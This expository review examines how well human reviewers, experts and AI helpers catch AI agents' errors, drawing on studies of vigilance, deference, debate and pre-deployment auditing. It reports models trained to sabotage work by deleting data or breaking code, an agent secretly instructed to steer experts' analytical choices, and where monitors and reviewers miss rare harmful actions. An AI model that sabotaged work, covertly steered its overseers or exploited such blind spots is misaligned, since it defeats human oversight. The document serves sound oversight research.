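People miss some targets only because they respond out of habit. In one experiment, the prevalence effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that they had seen the target but pressed the usual key. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* notes that corrections helped only marginally in later experiments with harder searches. Similarly, a developer who approves an obviously destructive command by reflex might notice the mistake a second later, but a chance to correct the decision would help little if the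 harmful action were hard to recognise.

The frequency of each kind of failure may matter as much as the overall failure rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-security game with 78 forbidden items. Players had a 92% success rate at finding items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may also have been less familiar with the rarest items. A reviewer who often sees an agent edit the wrong file could become good at catching that error and still miss the agent's first attempt to send customer data outside the company.

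### Separating the four conditions in a study

Suppose a study has participants review 20 actions, 10 of them harmful, with no time limit, and then 400 actions, four of them harmful, with five seconds for each. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 20%, the researchers cannot tell whether the cause was the deadline, the volume, the time spent reviewing or the rarity of failures. An organisation needs to know, because the remedies differ. Breaks may help a tired reviewer, but they leave less time for the same 400 actions. Hiring a second reviewer halves the number of actions each one reviews but doesn't change the proportion that are harmful.

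Using an automated monitor to remedy one of these conditions can worsen another, because it makes the harmful actions that reach the reviewer rarer. If 1% of actions are harmful and the monitor blocks 89% of those, about 0.11% of the remaining actions are harmful. The reviewer has far fewer harmful actions to stop, but may catch a smaller share of them.

Researchers cannot vary the conditions entirely independently, because two identities connect them:

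time on watch = number of actions × time per action

harmful actions seen = number of actions × base rate

If researchers double the number of actions in a one-hour session, reviewers have half as much time for each, and keeping the original pace would make the session twice as long. Researchers can separate the effects by comparing several combinations of number, pace and session length. In vigilance experiments, detection got worse when events came faster, even though the share of signals stayed constant, so rarity could not explain the decline. A study of agent reviewers could vary the pace in the same way, and could test the effect of a deadline by giving two groups identical actions, one with a countdown and one without.

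Existing studies of agent reviewers have mostly used frequent failures, which made up between 39% and 67% of the items in the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, Yan, and Dissanayake and colleagues. Participants who see failures this often have good reason to keep looking and to trust their suspicions, and a short session gives their attention little time to decline. They therefore probably catch a larger share of failures than they would at work. If reviewers of agents showed the same gap as the radiologists, a company relying on the test result would expect 120 of every 1,000 harmful actions to get through, but the real number would be 300. The size of the gap for agents is unknown, and it may be smaller where reviewers get no feedback or the work is varied enough to hold their attention.

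Practice can inflate the catch rate too. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who had trained with frequent signals later detected more than people who had trained with rare ones, even when signals were rare in the test. A practice round full of failures could have the same effect on reviewers, whatever the failure rate in the main session.

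## What expertise changes

An organisation that wants better-qualified reviewers can look for three kinds of expertise. Subject knowledge is an understanding of the work being reviewed, including things like the programming language or the company's refund rules. Tool knowledge is familiarity with how AI agents tend to behave, gained by using them often. Oversight training is practice in deciding what to check, finding evidence of a failure and stopping the agent in time. A developer who has used Claude Code every day for a year may have plenty of tool knowledge but no oversight training.

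### Knowing the subject and knowing the agent

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with silent defects in an agent's code, people who rated themselves as better Python programmers resolved more of the defects.

| Self-rated skill | People | Silent defects resolved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% | 2% to 48% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% | about 25% to 55% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% | 29% to 82% |

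The intervals are rough calculations that treat each task as independent. They are wide because the beginners' figure comes from 2 of 12 tasks and the advanced group's from 8 of 14. Across all 36 people, skill and success had a correlation of 0.34, which would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.041).

Beginners may lag less in noticing defects than in fixing them. In four tasks, participants recognised the defect but could not fix it. If beginners did all four of those tasks, they would have recognised half of their defects. Weak programming skill would then be less of a handicap than the table suggests for a reviewer who only has to reject bad work.

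People who often gave agents multi-step tasks were not measurably better or worse at resolving silent defects than people who seldom did. But with only 36 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant, and the correlation for programming skill only just did. A modest benefit from experience with agents could easily have gone undetected.

Subject knowledge can mean knowing the task rather than knowing how to program. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, and an AI model rated how well each user seemed to know the task. Users rated as novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The gap between occupations was smaller. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34%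 of the time and everyone else 29%. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. Such an accountant could probably have found the refund defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' gym task without reading any code.

However, these figures measure success at finishing work with an agent, not at catching its errors. The model counted passing tests as evidence of success, but tests don't catch silent defects. It also rated users' expertise partly by what they asked the agent to verify and how often they corrected it, so users who checked well were more likely to be rated as experts.

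### Experts who did not look

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to complete the same data-analysis task with the same agent. They had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using data that does not record who left. Without intervention, the agent invents a label for leaving from some of the variables and then predicts that label from the same variables. The resulting model has a measured accuracy of about 90% or more but provides no information about real departures. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

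Two of the eight participants with the most data-science expertise realised that their model was circular, while none of the less expert participants did. On questions about what they had built, the experts scored 51% on average and the others 22%, although with so few people this difference could be due to chance. Three of the experts scored zero. One of them had passed the whole task to three subagents, chose not to look at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before reading the result.

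Expertise seems to have made it possible, but not likely, for participants to understand their work well. Those who did had finished 30% of the required notebook on average, compared with 76% for those who understood it poorly. The half-hour limit probably worsened this trade-off between understanding the work and finishing it, since the company had originally given job applicants several days for the task.

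Trust in AI did not predict the quality of the work either. Participants who were more comfortable delegating to AI were much more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but the graders did not rate those results more highly.

### Physicians and a failing AI

In these experiments, the agent's quality stayed the same. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) instead tested what happens when an AI system deteriorates while people are using it. Forty-eight physicians each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the picture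 of the heart sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as a further sign that something was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where random guessing would have scored 50%. Because the AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, the physicians overrode it each time they answered correctly, so they caught 58% of its errors.

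Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline. Most participants had therefore overridden individual answers without concluding that the system was failing. That conclusion matters more in a hospital, because it would lead someone to switch the system off. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can monitor results across many patients, may be better able to detect such a decline than a physician under time pressure.

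Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and it is meant to help people notice when the AI contradicts a view they have already formed. It did not help, and in the last block this group scored 52% while the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. The 95% interval for the 12.5-point difference is about −2 to 27, so the result doesn't establish that judging first does harm, but any benefit in that block was probably small.

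The best evidence that the advice itself was to blame comes from the same group. Their accuracy before they saw the AI's answer did not measurably decline from block to block, even with the mismatched picture. Fatigue or harder recordings would probably have lowered it. Their confidence in these first answers did fall, and sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the system, perhaps because they remembered the 96%.

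The 48 "physicians" included 18 final-year medical students, and 22 of the 48 had no professional experience. Adjusting for work experience and self-rated skill did not change the conclusions, but the sample is too small to rule out that senior cardiologists would do better. The decline was much steeper than a hospital would normally see, and every participant completed the blocks in the same order.

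Expert reviewers can also raise false alarms by rejecting correct AI output. In the first block, the physicians with the AI's advice scored 81%, while the AI alone would have scored 90%. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes a similar result with radiologists. The AI outperformed two thirds of them, but access to its predictions did not improve their performance on average, and they often overrode it when it was confident. Expertise may encourage false alarms by giving people a reason to prefer their own view.

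### Decisions with no wrong answer

A heart sound is either normal or abnormal, so researchers can count how many of the AI's errors a physician corrects. But many expert decisions have more than one defensible answer. An analyst who wants to know whether a farm programme raised productivity could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. If the agent proposes one of these and the analyst agrees, the analyst hasn't missed an error, so researchers can't measure this oversight with a catch rate. Yet the choice of measure can determine the conclusion, and an organisation that relies on the analyst's judgment would want to know whether the analyst or the agent made that choice.

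Agreement alone does not answer this. If 70% of analysts prefer yield per hectare anyway and the agent always recommends it, they will agree at least 70% of the time even if they ignore the agent completely. In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, solved the problem by choosing the agent's preference with a coin flip. Deferral is then the difference

D = P(A | agent favours A) − P(A | agent favours B)

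where P(A | …) is the share of participants who choose option A. Chance alone decides which agent each person gets, so the two groups should be alike in every other respect. If participants ignore the agent, D is 0, however popular option A may be. If they always follow it, D is 1. The share of decisions that match the agent's preference is (1 + D) / 2, so people who ignore the agent will still match it half the time.

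The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention causes. Each worked with Claude Code for about an hour on data from a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to extend an advisory service to all farms or close it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four analytical decisions on the way to that recommendation:

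- which outcome to use, yield per hectare or yield per operating cost
- whether to compare farms' levels of productivity, with adjustments, or their changes over time
- whether to assess the whole membership or only the enrolled farms
- whether to count every farm equally or weight it by production.

The agent had hidden instructions to favour a particular option in each decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, it also had to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

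Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, which corresponds to a D of 0.72. The researchers registered four effects to measure, but only after the first 17 participants had started.

| What the agent's preference affected | Effect in percentage points | p |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
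| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a position already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |

The last row shows that the agent also influenced participants who had already taken a position. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, and must have switched about 7% of the time (60 − 53) when it agreed.

The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, possibly none. But its four earlier preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. If it is right, a participant could resist the agent's advice at the end and still reach the conclusion its earlier advice led to.

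Participants' accounts would not have revealed any of this. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they were not confused about what they had done. Some may simply have found the arguments convincing. KIberblick points out that a reviewer who checks such an analysis for mistakes would find nothing to object to, because each choice is defensible.

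The researchers did not find that greater expertise protected people. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. All the participants knew the method, so the trial cannot show whether experts defer less than beginners do.

Several features of the trial probably raised the 86%. The agent had instructions to take sides and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. In 77% of decisions, it stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and many participants may not have formed a view by then. The participants knew the statistics but were new to agriculture, and almost a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. An economist who has studied farms for 20 years might have firm views on how to measure a harvest.

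Deferring to the agent was not obviously a mistake, either. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, though it does not say how people came to work without the agent. The larger concern is that, without any hidden instructions, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten teams who consult it could therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

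*How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the trial, describes the usual assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter when an agent does the work. An organisation makes this assumption when it treats an expert's signature as proof of independent judgment, but for decisions like these the signature shows only that the expert found the result acceptable.

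### Advice labelled "AI" or "human"

Experts also respond to where they think advice comes from. The economists Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested this in an experiment published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026 and described in *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026). Education experts graded the same student work with the same recommended grades. The only difference was the label, which attributed the recommendations to an algorithm for some experts and to a human grader for others.

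Parker reports that the experts showed a gap 22% larger when they believed they were supervising an AI. When the recommended grade seemed too harsh, they raised it more if it was labeled as an AI's. The size of the effect is hard to judge because Parker gives no baseline and calls the gap an "equity gap" in one place and a difference in standards of correction in another. If the average correction were 5 points for a human grader, a 22% increase would make it 6.1.

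The label contained no information about whether a particular grade was right, so it could change only how ready the experts were to intervene, which in signal detection terms is a shift in the criterion c. This shift toward intervening is the opposite of automation bias. Software practitioners in the eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues likewise looked longer at code that they believed an AI had written. The label's effect does not show whether the extra corrections made the grades fairer.

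Researchers who compare reviewers of AI work with reviewers of human work therefore have to control whether the work is labeled as AI or human, as well as the work itself. Otherwise they may attribute a difference in catch rates to the agent's errors when the reviewers' expectations caused it.

### Training in oversight itself

European law requires healthcare facilities to appoint qualified people to supervise each high-risk AI system, according to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for these facilities. The guide says training should help clinicians avoid blindly accepting or reflexively dismissing the AI's output. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises an argument by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that involving a clinician is not enough. The clinician also needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene,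 none of which medical training supplies by itself.

There is much less evidence that training people to oversee AI works. The closest thing to a test is the second round of Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Participants resolved more silent defects after seeing their first-round results, but practice and suspicion may explain the gain. Nobody tested whether they would still check more carefully a month later, on work where defects are rare.

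The physician trial gives a reason to be careful about what such training teaches. Participants learned that the AI was 96% accurate, the sort of fact a training course would include. That figure stopped being true during the session, and having learned it may have made them slower to blame the AI. Developers now replace agents within months, so knowledge about a particular agent soon goes out of date. Teaching people to notice when an agent has changed might be more useful than teaching them how good it was, but Schlicker and colleagues leave dedicated training to future experiments.

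A course could also appear to work when it has only made reviewers more suspicious. Suppose it raises their catch rate from 40% to 60% and their false alarm rate from 5% to 13%. Their d′ is about 1.4 before and after, so they are more willing to refuse actions but no better at telling which ones are harmful. Telling them to refuse more often could have had the same effect.

### Losing skill through long use

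If subject knowledge helps people catch errors, and people keep that knowledge by doing the work, agents that take over the work may slowly make their reviewers worse at catching errors. Bainbridge made this argument about plant operators in 1983. It is more troubling for coding agents, because the developers who review code today learned to program without agents, and the next generation may learn with them.

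Some people say they notice their own skills fading. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's study of its own engineers, describes the same worry, that supervising Claude effectively requires the technical skills that relying on it may erode. These are impressions, and people are poor judges of their own ability. Testing people without AI after they have used it for a while would give stronger evidence. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2025 multicentre study by Budzyń and colleagues on the risk of skill loss among endoscopists exposed to AI during colonoscopies. That study was observational, so other changes at the centres over the same period could have contributed to its result.

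Other findings fit the argument less well. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, frequent users of agents did no worse than others, although their skills should have eroded most if long use erodes skill. This is weak evidence, because good programmers may have adopted agents earlier and lost some of an initial advantage. Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions suggests that knowing the problem matters more than a coding background, at least for getting work done. If the same is true of catching errors, a developer could forget much of a language's syntax and still review code well, provided they still understood what the software is for.

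Unfamiliarity with a particular piece of work can look like lasting skill loss. One data scientist in Ma and colleagues' study found it hard to go back to an analysis that the agent had built from the start, and said that exploring the data personally would have shown where to look. They still had their skills but lacked the knowledge that people normally gain by doing a task. Even an expert lacks this knowledge each time an agent does the work. Doing part of the work before handing over the rest could help immediately, whereas rebuilding a lost skill takes much longer.

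Requiring people to judge first might be worthwhile for this reason, even though it did not improve accuracy in the physician trial. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes more time. A session of an hour or two is too short to detect a loss of skill that takes a year, so researchers would have to measure how well people catch errors without help before and after many months of using an agent, and compare them with similar people who did not use one.

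### Which claims about experts hold up

The data suggest that people who know a subject better tend to catch more errors when there is a right answer and they take the time to look for mistakes. The size of the benefit is uncertain, and they still miss many errors. If Dissanayake and colleagues' rates held at work, replacing intermediate programmers with advanced ones would cut the silent defects that get through from about 61 in 100 to 43. The type of defect made a larger difference than the programmers' level.

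The data do not show that expertise protects people against an agent's influence. Experienced analysts mostly adopted preferences chosen by coin flip, and most of the physicians did not notice that their AI had stopped working. There is also no good evidence that long experience with agents makes someone a better reviewer, though the studies are too small to rule it out.

An organisation can reasonably require reviewers to know the subject, but it cannot infer from their qualifications what share of the agent's errors they will catch. It would have to measure that by testing them with the same agent. For decisions without a right answer, it could ask experts to write down their preference before seeing the agent's. The physician trial found no gain in accuracy from judging first, but a written record would at least show how often experts change their minds after seeing the agent's preference.

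## Giving the reviewer help from AI and better interfaces

Some reviewers miss errors because they lack the knowledge to recognise them, and more time or a clearer prompt may not help. One proposed remedy is a helper, a second AI model that finds evidence, points out flaws or presents arguments about the agent's work. The idea comes from research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems whose knowledge exceeds their own.

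A written critique is the simplest kind of help. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which people who saw a model's critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided. But summaries are fairly easy to check, and models sometimes invent flaws in their critiques. The help can also replace the reviewer's own thinking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a person "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the helper, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person. If the helper makes the same mistakes as the agent, a reviewer who defers to it will approve them.

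### Person, AI and both together

To judge whether an AI helper is worth having, researchers need to know how well the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together do the same work. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates this with two tasks from one research project.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
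| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but using its answers unchecked would have been more accurate. With the birds, people and AI did better together than either did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

Their meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The comparison with the better of the two is slightly unfair to the combination, because researchers identify the better one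 by its measured score, which luck may have raised.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and checked small samples of the agents' work themselves. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of those results came with a measurement of the AI alone, so the other 91% cannot show whether the person added anything to the AI. In those 171, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18).

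Explanations from an AI may mainly help people who find out afterwards whether the AI was right, which reviewers at work rarely do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies from the 2024 review. When participants saw explanations and also learned the correct answers, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = 0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). When participants saw explanations but got no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, −0.48 to −0.11). Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the contrast.

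When an AI helps the reviewer, "AI alone" can mean either accepting all of the agent's work unreviewed or letting the helper decide what to stop. A study needs results for both to show what the reviewer contributes. In Anthropic's trial of approval prompts, for example, the testers would have added very little to what the monitor stopped on its own.

### When the helper shares the agent's errors

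A helper is most valuable when it notices what the agent got wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same statements, and calculated how often both accept a false one:

FA = e₁e₂ + ρ√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]

Here FA is the rate of false agreement, e₁ and e₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose an agent and its helper each accept 20% of false statements. If their errors are uncorrelated, both accept the same 4% of false statements. With a correlation of 0.36, this share rises to 9.8%, and the helper flags none of these statements.

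An organisation might try to avoid this by choosing a helper from a different family of models. In tests of 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues found that this lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but hardly changed false agreement, which was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another method of reading the models' judgments, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). False agreement changed little because lowering the correlation does not change the first term of the formula, which depends only on how often each model is wrong. A more accurate helper may therefore be a better choice than a more different one.

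People may be useful because their errors are less alike than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that researchers have to measure whether a person's errors are independent of a machine's, and that a badly organised review easily destroys that independence. For example, a reviewer who reads only an AI helper's summary of a trace will miss whatever the helper left out.

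### Debate between two models

In debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers before a judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), consultancy has the same structure as the ordinary situation in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

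*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed 507 judgments by people recruited online. The questions covered ten technical topics, such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. For each question, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read the arguments and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the single advocate. Participants could question the advocate, which defended whichever statement the researchers had assigned to it.

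| | Debate | Single advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong answers changed to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Right answers changed to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

The low starting scores result largely from the design. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar subjects and balanced the numbers of people who started with true and false general beliefs about them, such as whether anyone has achieved controlled fusion. Across all the human groups, 48.5% of first answers were right, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group happened to start lower, so some of its improvement could be a drift back towards 50%. But drift would change right and wrong answers about equally often, as happened with the single advocate. After a debate,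 participants changed 35% of their wrong answers and only 11% of their right ones.

Debate therefore seems to have helped, but participants were still wrong 42% of the time, and the 95% interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%. Accuracy among people with false general beliefs rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the wrong statement. The single advocate made participants more confident without making them more accurate, so a company that asked reviewers only about their confidence would have preferred it to the debate.

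The highest human score, 65.3%, came from weighted voting, in which more confident judges count for more. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes by combining the answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, which never met. The groups' weighted vote was right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Individual participants in the three experiments that supplied these answers scored between 54% and 63% after the debate, so voting itself may have added only a few points, and it required three reviewers per decision. Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in groups that talked after the debate.

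The researchers also ran the debates with AI models as judges, and most gained little or did worse. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models could often answer correctly before the debate, so they had less room to improve than people did. When the researchers instructed models to start from true or false beliefs, GPT-4o improved significantly, by 7 points, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 10.

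These results are a reason not to replace human participants with models when testing an aid. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with false beliefs became less accurate after a debate (from 13% to 8%) and more accurate after hearing a single advocate (from 11% to 21%). People with false beliefs became more accurate after a debate and slightly less accurate after hearing the advocate. A developer who tested both aids only on this model would have picked the wrong one for people who start with false beliefs.

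A full debate also takes time to read, and a single critique may provide most of the benefit. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested AI judges on programming and logic problems. A critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping judges from endorsing wrong answers, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The study had only five pairings and no human judges, so it is only a hypothesis that critics help people under the same conditions. An experiment could test this by recording whether reviewers run the failing example a critic gives them or accept the critic's claim without checking it. It should also record which flaw reviewers report,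 because a judge can correctly reject a solution without having found what is wrong with it, as *FindTheFlaws* points out.

### Checking an AI that is usually right

Reviewers usually know that the agent they oversee is right most of the time, so they have a reason to believe it before they start checking. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested help for reviewers in this position. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants in both studies knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of questions.

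In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, questioned a GPT-3.5 model, then answered again. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model, but the model itself was right 75% of the time. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis. Offering a bonus made no measurable difference.

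These figures give a catch rate of 37.5% and a false alarm rate of about 18%. The model was wrong once per participant, or 192 times, and participants ended with the right answer in 72 of those cases. They rejected roughly 103 of its 576 right answers. Participants therefore lost more right answers than they gained, which is why the combination scored below the model alone. But both errors count equally toward accuracy. If accepting a wrong answer were more than about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one, these reviewers would have been worth having. Not all of the 72 corrections came from good checking, since in 20 of them the model itself gave the right answer during the conversation.

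The second study gave people far more opportunity to check the AI's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer to each one and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. For half of the freelancers, GPT-4 also listed points to look up, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word. People with the list scored 73% and people without it scored 74%. In the first of two waves of participants, those with the list did significantly worse. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better suggestions might have helped.

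Ten more people did the research without AI and also scored 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study, though the group is small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Participants were more confident in the AI's answers after doing the research, even when those answers were wrong, so the research seems to have strengthened mistaken beliefs. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who found support for any of the AI's claims became more confident in its conclusion. Similarly, a developer might confirm that an agent used the right library and feel surer that its calculation is correct.

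An influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues had a more encouraging result: people who consulted a model did better than either the model alone or people without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who talked to the model for longer were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. They suggest that participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy helps only when people know things the model doesn't, so its benefit should shrink as models improve.

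### Evidence instead of verdicts

AI help can work when reviewers get the right cases and the right information. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers and an AI fact-checker assess 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini.

| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding where it was unsure | 89.3% |
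| The same, with AI-supplied evidence for the people | 91.3% |

The AI had low confidence in its answers on 280 sentences. It was right on 60.5% of these and people were right on 71.3%, so giving them to people produced about 30 more correct answers overall. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same data, so the gain might be somewhat smaller on new sentences. The method also depends on the AI's confidence being low when its answer is wrong. It got about 125 of the remaining sentences wrong, and nobody reviewed those.

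The evidence consisted of search results and quotations. People relied on the AI too much when the display also gave its verdict, explanation and confidence. Shown only the evidence, they benefited when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong. The green check marks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' redesigned traces showed a verdict and may have had a similar effect. Another option is to hide the AI's verdict until people have formed their own, although this did not help the physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' trial.

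The benefit in the fact-checking study disappeared as participants gained practice. Even the evidence stopped helping, and the displays that influenced them most began to reduce their accuracy. An aid that helps newcomers may therefore slow down or mislead experienced reviewers, and a single short session would not reveal the change.

### An auditor with an automated assistant

Anthropic tested a person and an AI assistant together in the kind of audit it performs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and did not train the other two to do so. An automated auditing agent tested the models in about 700 scenarios, producing roughly 2,100 transcripts with scores and summaries.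 A human auditor, who did not know which models had been trained to sabotage, then had two hours to classify the five models.

The auditor classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two. The automated agent's overall report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other odd behaviour. The auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. For this kind of work, a ranked list with links to the original transcripts may be more useful than a better summary.

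The result comes from one auditor, a co-author of the study who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits. Someone guessing at random would classify all five models correctly about 3% of the time, or 10% if they knew there were three saboteurs. The study also has no result for a person working without the assistant, so the assistant's contribution is unmeasured. It was probably essential, because an unaided person would have had less than four seconds per transcript. The saboteurs did not try to hide and sometimes stated their intentions outright. If a model's sabotage looked like honest mistakes, no single transcript might stand out, and neither the scores nor the auditor's reading would reveal much.

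## How to design a rigorous study of reviewer and agent

Researchers can avoid gaps like the missing comparison in Anthropic's audit if they decide exactly what they want to estimate before they recruit anyone.

Suppose a company lets a coding agent change its billing software while customers are using it. An automated monitor screens every action, and a developer approves or refuses each one the monitor lets through. The developer's time is expensive, and the company wants to know how much harm this person prevents. The question is realistic because Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a business runs on), even though it made its monitor the default for many customers.

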